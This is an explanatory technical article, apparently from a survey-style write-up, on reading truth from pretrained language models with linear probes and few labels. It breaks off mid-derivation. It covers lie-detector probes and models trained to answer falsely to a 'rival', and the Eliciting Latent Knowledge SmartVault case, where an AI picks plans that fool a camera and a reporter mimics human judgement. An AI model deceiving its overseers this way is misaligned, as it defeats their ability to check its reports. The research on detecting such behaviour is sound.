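# Reading Truth from Pretrained Language Models with Few Labels

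## What it means for a model to represent truth already

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text. Developers first train it only to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, which produces a pretrained model (also called a base model). Most then add post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. The pretraining text includes errors, fiction and propaganda, so predicting it well sometimes means predicting false sentences. But being able to tell true statements from false ones improves prediction on a great deal of text, so training may produce an internal representation of truth as a by-product.

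Researchers look for a representation of truth in the activations a model computes as it processes text. They call their target latent knowledge, meaning information that a model encodes but does not reliably output. A few examples labeled true or false have sometimes been enough to train a classifier that extracts this knowledge, and some methods use no labels. The obvious explanation is that the model already had the concept of truth and the examples only identified it as the one the researchers wanted. The competing explanation is that the classifier learned a distinction from the examples that the model never represented as a single concept.

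### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step as

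$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling. Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$. Since every component adds its output to what was there before, the activations at any layer equal the starting list plus everything the layers have written so far. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final token into probabilities for the next one.

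In the sentence "The city of Paris is in France," the model's initial activations at the token "France" reflect little beyond the word itself. Attention adds information from "Paris" and "city", and later layers can then compute whether the city is in the country. The whole statement is available to the model only at its end, so researchers usually read the activations there, at the last word or the full stop.

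A direction is a fixed list of numbers $w$, the same length as the activations $h$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives one score, the projection $w \cdot h$. Much of the research on model internals assumes that a concept can correspond to a direction, with the projection measuring how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and whether it holds for truth is an open empirical question. If it does, there is a truth direction, along which true statements score high and false ones low.

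### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to find such a direction without changing the model. Researchers run labelled statements through the model, save the activations from one layer, and fit the probe to them. Each label is an outside judgement that the statement is true ($y=1$) or false ($y=0$).

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability,

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

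and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, by minimising $-\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(h_i))\,\right]$. The difference-in-means probe needs no such search. Its direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The two methods can disagree even on clean data, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, pointed out. Imagine a model with only two numbers per token. It records truth by adding $(1,0)$ for a true statement and $(-1,0)$ for a false one. It also records the topic, adding $(3,3)$ for geography and $(-3,-3)$ for arithmetic. Four statements then give these activations:

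| Statement | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Logistic regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, geography | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |
| True, arithmetic | (−2, −3) | −4 | 1 |
| False, geography | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| False, arithmetic | (−4, −3) | −8 | −1 |

The true statements average $(1,0)$ and the false ones $(-1,0)$, so the difference-in-means direction is $(2,0)$. This direction lies exactly along the line where the imaginary model stores truth, but it still misranks one pair because topic also affects the first number. Logistic regression finds the direction $(1,-1)$ (the table omits its overall scale), which cancels the effect of topic and classifies all four statements correctly.

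Logistic regression performs better on this dataset, but it has not found the model's truth direction. Suppose that in new material long sentences add $(0,2)$. A long true statement about geography then sits at $(4,5)$. Its logistic regression score falls from 1 to −1, so the probe labels it false, while its difference-in-means score stays at 8. When the test data resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct the difference-in-means probe for leaks from other features by multiplying its direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each class. They omit this correction when they test on new kinds of statement.

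### Scores, held-out tests and prompts

Accuracy depends on where one puts the cut-off between "true" and "false". To avoid that choice, many studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true example scores above a randomly chosen false one. The table has four such pairs. The difference-in-means probe orders three of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, and logistic regression gets 1.0, while guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe orders almost every pair backwards, so its scores are highly informative but have the wrong sign.

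A probe with thousands of parameters can memorise a small training set, so researchers score it on examples held out of training. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset and test on the other 20%. They also run a harder test, called transfer, in which a probe trained on one dataset, such as statements about which city is in which country, has to classify another, such as statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A random split cannot replace transfer, because any accidental regularity in a dataset is likely to appear in both parts of the split.

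Researchers usually compare probes with prompting. In zero-shot prompting, the researcher asks for an answer without giving worked examples and checks which possible answer the model assigns a higher probability. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved cases, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan. This statement is: TRUE", before the unsolved one. The solved cases are also labeled, so a fair comparison with a probe should count their labels.

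Prompting can fall well short of what a probe extracts. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, measured both on ten question-answering and classification datasets. Zero-shot prompting averaged 62.8% accuracy over five models of the time, and 67.2% once they shifted the cut-off so that the two answers came up equally often. Logistic regression on the activations, with several hundred labels per dataset, reached 83.7%. It is tempting to call the sixteen points in between latent knowledge. But several hundred labels might also have taught the probe the task, and the accuracies alone cannot tell these apart. (The paper is better known for Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses no labels.)

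### Four targets that studies merge

Research under the heading of truth measures at least four different things, and on easy examples they nearly always coincide.

One possible target is whether a statement is true. Marks and Tegmark keep to this target by using only plain declarative sentences, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". By their definition, a question followed by an answer has no truth value. They also don't count obedience as truth. A model that writes "Paris is in Egypt" when asked for a wrong answer has followed the instruction, but the sentence is false.

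Another target is whether the model's own answer is correct. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had three small post-trained models answer trivia questions and marked the answers. A probe trained directly on "correct" and "incorrect" labels can succeed by detecting the length or phrasing that happens to go with wrong answers. To prevent this, they appended "True" or "False" to each answer and labelled whether the appended word was right. They balanced the four combinations, so length and style alone predict the label no better than chance. On the original dataset, the ordinary probe did better for two of the three models. On two unfamiliar datasets, the balanced probe did better in five of six comparisons, for example 0.74 against 0.65 AUROC for Gemma-2-2b on one of them. Some of the gain may come from the two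 probes reading different tokens. A signal such as the model's uncertainty about its own answer could predict correctness here but be useless for judging whether a statement somebody else wrote is true.

Honesty concerns the relation between what a model outputs and what it holds true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a lie relative to the model's "default belief", the answer that the helpful assistant gives consistently when nothing encourages it to lie. Under this definition, a model can be honest but wrong. The notion is hard to apply to a pretrained model, because it has no default assistant character whose answers could set the standard.

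*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a task in which the truth can differ from the answer a model ought to give. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted only to those trials could be reading either. For a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, such a probe scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted to ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information about the true bit was still present. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the two labels.

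A similar ambiguity affects lie detectors. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) places true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the true statements go against what the user expects. Many probes that pass ordinary lie-detection tests fail on these statements.

The last target is whether a text is likely, or widely believed. Confusing this with truth is the biggest concern for pretrained models, because they are trained to predict likely text. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely truth and likelihood match in Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. Truth and the log probability of the sentence correlated at 0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country, and at 0.95 for Spanish translations. For the negated versions of these datasets, the correlations reversed to −0.63 and −0.89. For example, the model's most probable country after "The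 city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes fitted to likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict, so the truth probes detect more than plausibility.

Common belief is harder to exclude. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that the direction separating false claims people once accepted from other falsehoods is nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. This is some evidence that a model encodes whether people believe a claim separately from whether it is true. However, the result concerns past beliefs rather than what most writers believe now, and the paper warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

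### The problem of latent knowledge

The concern that a probe might read human opinion rather than truth predates most of these experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, explains it with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans will look good because they put a picture in front of the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but people who watch the video cannot see the tampering.

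The natural remedy is to train a "reporter", an added component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers, so the training cases must be simple enough for people to tell what happened. The hope is that a reporter that is right on these simple cases will also be right on cases nobody can check, which researchers now call easy-to-hard generalization.

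Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would score equally well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. The two give identical answers on every case that people judge correctly, so the training data provide no reason to prefer either. They differ only on cases where people would be fooled, which are the cases the reporter is needed for. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not.

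This worst-case argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but it does not establish how often it would. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This difficulty may be more acute for a language model than for the SmartVault, because estimating what people would say helps a model predict human writing. A probe trained on human labels could find either that estimate or the model's representation of what is true.

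Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this problem in language models. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". A probe fitted to Alice's examples could detect either the correct answer or what the model will output. These differ on Bob's examples, so the researchers can use those examples to test which one the probe detects. They can also fit the probe to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and test it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, which reproduces the gap in the SmartVault example between what people can label and what they need to know.

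### Pointing to a concept or teaching it

Training a linear probe leaves the model unchanged, so the labels affect only the classifier. The two hypotheses differ in what the classifier learns from those labels. In the first, pretraining has already produced a representation that separates true from false across many subjects, and the classifier only learns to pick it out from the model's other features. In the second, the activations contain more specific information (which words occur, which names go together, how a sentence is built), and the classifier learns to combine pieces of it into something that matches "true" on the training material.

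The doubt about whether a probe detects what a model encodes or simply learns the task itself goes back to research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe to predict a random tag assigned to each word in the vocabulary. A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Training on fewer sentences lowered accuracy more on the random tags than on the real ones, which is some reason to think that when a probe needs few labels, the model already represents the structure.

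Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make the contrast more exact for fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights. They call the two cases eliciting and teaching. In eliciting, the right rule is one of a limited number of candidates, and a single example can identify it if no other candidate fits that example. With true/false labels and candidates that divide evenly on each example, every label halves the list, so ten labels can pick one rule out of 1,024. For teaching, suppose a task consists of 100 separate pieces, the learner must see each piece at least once, and examples arrive at random. Seeing them all takes about 519 examples on average, and until then the learner fails on the pieces it has not seen. These models of learning are deliberately simple, so they support the general contrast but not any particular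 number for truth probes.

If labels only point to a representation of truth that the model already has, accuracy should rise steeply over the first few labels and then plateau at a level that depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If labels teach the classifier the distinction, accuracy should climb slowly for as long as new labels add new material. The two accounts also differ on transfer. Under pointing, a probe fitted to statements about cities should also work on arithmetic, negated sentences and questions harder than any in the training set. A taught classifier should fall towards chance on material its labels didn't cover, and below chance where a pattern it relied on reverses, as the link between plausibility and truth does under negation.

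Neither measurement is conclusive alone. A superficial feature such as sentence length is also quick to find, so a steep curve may only mean that the labels picked out the wrong feature. Poor transfer may mean that a model has several narrower notions of truth rather than none. Some cases are intermediate. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned on the codes of a medical vocabulary, they learned facts fastest if they already held them weakly but could not state them reliably.

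Neither test rules out the human simulator. If a pretrained model represents what people would generally accept, a few labels could pick out that representation, and the resulting probe would transfer well across every subject on which people are right. Evidence that labels pick out an existing concept therefore doesn't show which concept it is, and more labels of the same kind don't help as long as truth and common opinion agree on all of them.

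## What a small number of labels can establish

A linear probe that fits fifty labels perfectly could have fitted fifty random labels just as well. But a few labels can be strong evidence only if the model's activations already narrow down what the probe might learn.

### Why a perfect fit proves nothing

Suppose a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and we have fifty statements labelled true or false. A linear probe fits the labels if its direction $w$ makes $w \cdot h_i$ positive for every true statement and negative for every false one, where $h_i$ is the activation vector for statement $i$. A stricter requirement, that each score be exactly $+1$ or $-1$, gives fifty linear equations in 4,096 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any choice of signs, provided that no activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, some probe fits each of the $2^{50}$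 (about a quadrillion) possible labellings of the fifty statements.

The information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. For $p$ points in $N$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The points must be in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If some plane that produces a given labelling of the existing points also passes through the new point, shifting the plane slightly puts the new point on either side, so that labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one way. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one dimension, so $C(p,N-1)$ labellings extend in two ways. Hence $C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$,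 and applying this repeatedly gives the formula. When $p$ is no larger than $N$, the count is $2^p$, so every labelling is possible.

Memorisation is still possible beyond $N$ points. Cover (1964) showed in an earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, that a random labelling of $2N$ points has an even chance of being separable. In 4,096 dimensions, this means 8,192 randomly labelled points.

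In the same report, Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some of the planes that fit the training labels put it on one side and some put it on the other. With fifty labels in 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. For $p$ random labels in a large number of dimensions $N$, his formula implies that nearly all new points stay ambiguous up to $p = 2N$. Beyond that, the ambiguous share falls as $1/(p/N-1)$. Reducing this share to one in ten would take eleven labels per dimension, or about 45,000 labels.

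Real probes do far better than this. Cover pointed to two things he left out of his calculation: examples of the same class tend to cluster together, and training procedures tend to put the plane midway between the classes. So a probe trained on fifty labels can work, but only if the activations are arranged helpfully. Fitting the training labels doesn't establish that they are, so the probe has to be tested on held-out statements.

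Some recent studies train probes on meaningless labels as a control. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three models that process images and text. Held-out accuracy averaged about 0.48, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. Probes that detected whether the model had received the image reached at least 0.99. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of a three-way task across thirteen models, and accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 to an average of 0.332. These controls are good at catching leaks between training and test data, but they give little evidence about which feature a successful probe reads, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every feature at once.

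Ten labels may be enough to build a good probe, but testing whether it is good takes more, and a fair count includes these held-out labels. Hoeffding's inequality, which Lampert's lecture notes *Statistical Machine Learning 2015/16* use for a related purpose, bounds the error in a measured accuracy. With 100 test labels, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the measured accuracy is within about 14 percentage points of the true accuracy.

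### Choosing among ready-made candidates

Suppose that pretraining has produced $M$ candidate directions, each with a fixed cut-off, and that one of them classifies every statement correctly. A researcher draws $n$ labelled statements at random, discards every candidate that misclassifies any of them, and picks any one of the remaining candidates. How large must $n$ be before the researcher can trust that candidate?

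Call a candidate bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of statements. A bad candidate gets one random statement right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives all $n$ with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are fewer than $M$ bad candidates. The chance that at least one survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is below $Me^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this risk below $\delta$, it is enough that

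$$n \ge \frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the researcher accepts a 5% risk of choosing a candidate that is wrong more than a tenth of the time. The table gives the number of labels this requires, along with two variants from Lampert's notes.

| Candidates ($M$) | One perfect, others arbitrary | One perfect, others at chance | None perfect |
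|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 5 | 877 |
| 100 | 77 | 11 | 1,659 |
| 1,000,000 | 169 | 25 | 3,501 |

In the first case, each tenfold increase in $M$ adds 23 labels, so going from a hundred candidates to a million adds only 92. The number of dimensions doesn't affect this count. So if the model already has truth as one candidate among many, relatively few labels can identify it, even in a very long list. Lampert shows that $\log_2((M-1)/\delta)$ labels are enough when every wrong candidate performs at chance, because each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones.

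The last column is probably closer to practice, because a model's truth direction will misclassify some statements and the people who label the data will make mistakes too. The researcher therefore cannot discard a candidate after one error, and has to estimate every candidate's error rate. The guarantee is also weaker, since the chosen candidate's error rate is only within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's. The number of labels needed now grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but still only with the logarithm of $M$. These are all worst-case guarantees, so fewer labels may well be enough.

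The proof works only if the candidates are fixed before anyone draws the labels. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, notes from a Princeton course on machine learning theory, show how easy it is to make the mistake of applying the survival argument directly to the one candidate that the procedure picked, which would remove $M$ from the bound. The procedure picked that candidate because it fitted these labels, so its success on them is no longer a matter of chance. $M$ is therefore at least 400 for a researcher who tries ten prompts on each of forty layers and reports the best combination.

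An ordinary linear probe can point in any direction, so it has infinitely many candidates. The guarantee then depends, roughly, on how many different labellings those candidates can produce on $n$ statements. If the direction is known and only the cut-off and the sign remain to be chosen, Schapire and Mittal count $2n$ labellings, which is 100 for fifty statements. A free direction in 4,096 dimensions can produce all $2^{50}$. Replacing $M$ with $2^n$ changes the requirement to $n \ge (n\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, which no $n$ satisfies when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The guarantee becomes useful only when there are many more labels than dimensions.

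In intermediate cases, the model may confine what matters to a few directions without singling out truth among them. *The Geometry of Saturation* (2026) summarises a result by Tripuraneni and colleagues that applies here. The part of the error that labels can reduce is proportional to $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels and $r$ the number of shared directions. With $r=5$, a probe needs labels in proportion to five dimensions instead of 4,096. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) assume that a representation already stores each concept as a separate variable, and ask how many labels it takes to match variables to concepts. The error in their main theorem shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, and depends on the number of variables only through a logarithm. In its simplest form, the theorem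 requires the correlation between any two variables to stay below 1/14, but truth and plausibility are far more correlated than that in most text.

All of these results assume that the model already represents the concept, so none of them can show that a pretrained model has a truth direction. Success with few labels does support that assumption, because without helpful structure a probe in 4,096 dimensions would need thousands of labels. But a real probe searches every direction rather than choosing from a list, so the bound applies only to the extent that training favours a small number of prominent directions.

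### Counting the bits a probe needs

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how many labels it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and the number of labels needed together by treating the probe as a way of compressing labels. In their setup, a sender who has the activations and the labels must send the labels to a receiver who has only the activations. Without a probe, a label with $K$ possible values takes $\log_2 K$ bits to send, so a true/false label takes one bit. With a shared probe, a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave it. This is close to zero if the probe was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong.

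In what Voita and Titov call the online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all $n$ labels have gone through. The total is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=t_1+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the probe gave to the correct value of label $j$ after training only on the blocks before it. The sender never has to transmit the probe's weights, because the receiver can repeat the training.

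In an invented example, 64 true/false labels would take 64 bits to encode without a probe. For simplicity, each probe assigns the correct label the same probability throughout a block.

| Labels sent | Trained on | Fast probe: probability of correct label | Cost (bits) | Slow probe: probability of correct label | Cost (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | none | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
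| 9–16 | 8 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 5.9 |
| 17–32 | 16 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 6.6 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Total | | | 10.1 | | 22.9 |

The two probes do equally well on the last 32 labels, so a test of the finished probes would not distinguish them, but their code lengths differ by more than a factor of two. A learning curve plots a probe's loss against the number of training labels, and its height at each block is the code length per label in that block. The total code length is therefore the area under the curve, drawn in steps.

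Voita and Titov also split the total into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to send the labels if the sender and receiver both had the finished probe from the start, here about 4.7. The second is the number of extra bits needed to learn the probe, 5.3 for the fast one and 18.2 for the slow one. Donoway and colleagues used a difference of this kind, the excess description length, to separate eliciting from teaching. Naming one of $M$ candidates takes $\log_2 M$ bits, so learning the fast probe took about as many bits as picking one direction out of 40, and learning the slow probe took about as many as picking one out of 300,000.

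On real data, code length distinguished real labels from random ones in a case where accuracy was misleading. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison of real parts of speech with random tags on ELMo, using a small neural network as the probe. On the lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit, and the real ones took 173. Of ten versions of the probe, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave the real tags a shorter code.

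These experiments used about 950,000 labelled words, far more than a handful of statements. With a few dozen labels, the total code length also depends a good deal on which examples come first. A short code only means that the labels follow something easy to read from the activations, which need not be truth.

### Control tasks

The random tags come from the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang introduced to measure how much a probe can memorise. Every occurrence of a word has the same tag, so a probe that has memorised the tags of individual words can succeed on held-out sentences. It could not do so if the labels were shuffled example by example. Because the tags are random, grammar does not help predict them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the small neural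 network.

Selectivity can change how we interpret a comparison between probes. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer was slightly more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. They also found that the neural network probe often tagged names ending in "s", such as the "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They hypothesize that it detected "looks plural" and "is a name" separately and combined them. If so, the probe was building its own category out of simpler parts, which is also a concern with truth probes.

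A comparable control for truth would give each city a random label and attach it to every sentence about that city. If a probe did nearly as well on new sentences with these labels as with the real ones, it might have succeeded on the real labels by remembering cities. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a more targeted version. Its probes predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the labels' link with position but breaks their other links with the activations. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for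 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Low selectivity can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contains nothing that helps a probe predict random labels. Each tag depends only on the word, and the model represents which word it is processing.

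High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes truth, though Barez and colleagues take it to show that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. A probe that reads how plausible a sentence sounds would also easily beat a random control, since plausibility is a real feature of the activations and goes along with truth on most statements.

### What no number of labels can settle

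Let $f$ be a candidate that follows truth and $g$ one that follows what people believe. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(f \mid \text{labels})}{P(g \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)} \times \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid f)}{P(\text{labels} \mid g)}.$$

If $f$ and $g$ agree on every labelled case, the last fraction is 1, and the labels leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. Fokkema and colleagues face the same problem. When two variables are completely correlated, their method cannot identify the right one "no matter how much data we have", so they have to assume that the variables are not completely correlated.

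This doesn't contradict the bound on $M$ candidates, because $\varepsilon$ in that bound is the error rate on statements from the same source as the labeled ones. If truth and belief always agree on those statements, $g$ makes no errors and is as good a choice as $f$. Held-out accuracy can't separate them either if the test statements also come from that source. This is why such labels can't rule out the human simulator, a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would.

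Jayabahu calls such complete agreement "perfect aliasing". In the secret-bit game, a probe fitted only to ally trials is both a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe. The two labels are opposite on every rival trial, so the probe's AUROCs for them on those trials must sum to 1. What the probe follows depends on things other than the labels. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes fitted to ally trials under different system prompts were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 as a truth detector and the other 0.986. Results also varied by layer. Several probes ranked rival trials perfectly at earlier layers but almost entirely backwards at the final layer.

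Truth and belief rarely agree so completely in ordinary data, but rare disagreements are hard to find by random sampling. If the two differ on a fraction $q$ of statements, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen statements include no such case is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, a researcher needs 299 labels when $q$ is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. Choosing the cases deliberately takes far fewer labels. "Bats are blind" is false but widely believed, so one correct label on it is evidence against $g$, and a few dozen common misconceptions and surprising facts provide more such evidence than thousands of sentences about capital cities.

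The test set needs the same care. If 20 of 1,000 test statements are misconceptions, a probe that always follows popular belief instead of truth still scores 98%. Accuracy on those 20 has to be reported separately to show that the probe gets them all wrong.

Even well-chosen examples rule out only those alternatives to truth that they distinguish from it. Common misconceptions, for instance, distinguish truth from popular belief but not from expert opinion, and many other alternatives may remain. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, because this helps predict what they write. They also point out that a label records what people think is true, or what they think the model knows, and that there is no settled way to establish what it does know.

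Distinguishing truth from the best human opinion requires a correct label on a question that experts get wrong. People can sometimes get such a label later, if an experiment or discovery settles the question. Until then, whether a probe finds truth or expert opinion depends on which one the model represents more prominently, which in turn depends on pretraining.

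## How predicting text could produce a representation of truth

Language models are pretrained without labels for which sentences are true. Storing facts helps a model predict text, since a model that has stored the capital of France can complete "The capital of France is". It is less obvious why representing whether an earlier sentence is true would help. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If so, representing whether earlier sentences are true helps a model predict later ones.

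### What the judgement is worth

Suppose half of all documents give only correct attributes (the capital of a country, say) and half give only wrong ones, with four possible attributes each time. A model that knows the facts but ignores which kind of document it is reading should give the correct attribute a probability of 1/2 and each wrong one 1/6. Its uncertainty about the next attribute is

$$\tfrac12\log_2 2 + 3\cdot\tfrac16\log_2 6 \approx 1.79 \text{ bits}.$$

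Once a model has identified the kind of document, its uncertainty about each attribute is zero in accurate documents and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in the others, an average of 0.79 bits. This is exactly one bit less per attribute than if it hadn't identified the kind. One earlier sentence is enough to identify it, provided the model has learned the fact that sentence is about.

Ravfogel and colleagues draw false attributes from the whole list, so a "false" document is sometimes correct by chance. With four attributes, that lowers the saving to 0.55 bits. As the list grows, the saving approaches $-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of true documents. This limit is one bit when $\rho$ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when $\rho$ is 0.99.

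The saving doesn't depend on either kind of document being true. If the inaccurate documents all gave the same wrong attribute, knowing the kind would still save one bit, but the two kinds would be equally consistent. In the data that Ravfogel and colleagues use, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. A model could therefore learn to track whether a statement agrees with most of its training text, which is close to the "commonly believed" interpretation that is hard to rule out for truth probes.

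Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether learning to predict text leads a model to favour correct solutions over wrong ones. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution his generator could produce, and measured the correct solution's share. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and three smaller ones scored below 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. The correct solution did beat one false rule of a different design, so consistency doesn't fully explain the result. The scores measure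 what the models would write rather than what their activations encode, but they give little reason to expect prediction alone to separate truth from coherent errors.

Evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled each event mentioned. Two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. "The talks did not take place" contains a certain-false event and may be a true sentence. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, which doesn't establish that false statements do.

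### A transformer with one layer

Ravfogel and colleagues built a very small model to see how one could compute truth. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The model averages information from the tokens so far, passes it through one trained matrix $W$, adds the result to the current token's activations, and normalises the resulting list of numbers by rescaling it to a fixed length. Each token has two entries in the list, one as an input and one as a prediction.

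After training, the matrix treats a subject $x$ and an attribute $y$ in opposite ways:

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y.$$

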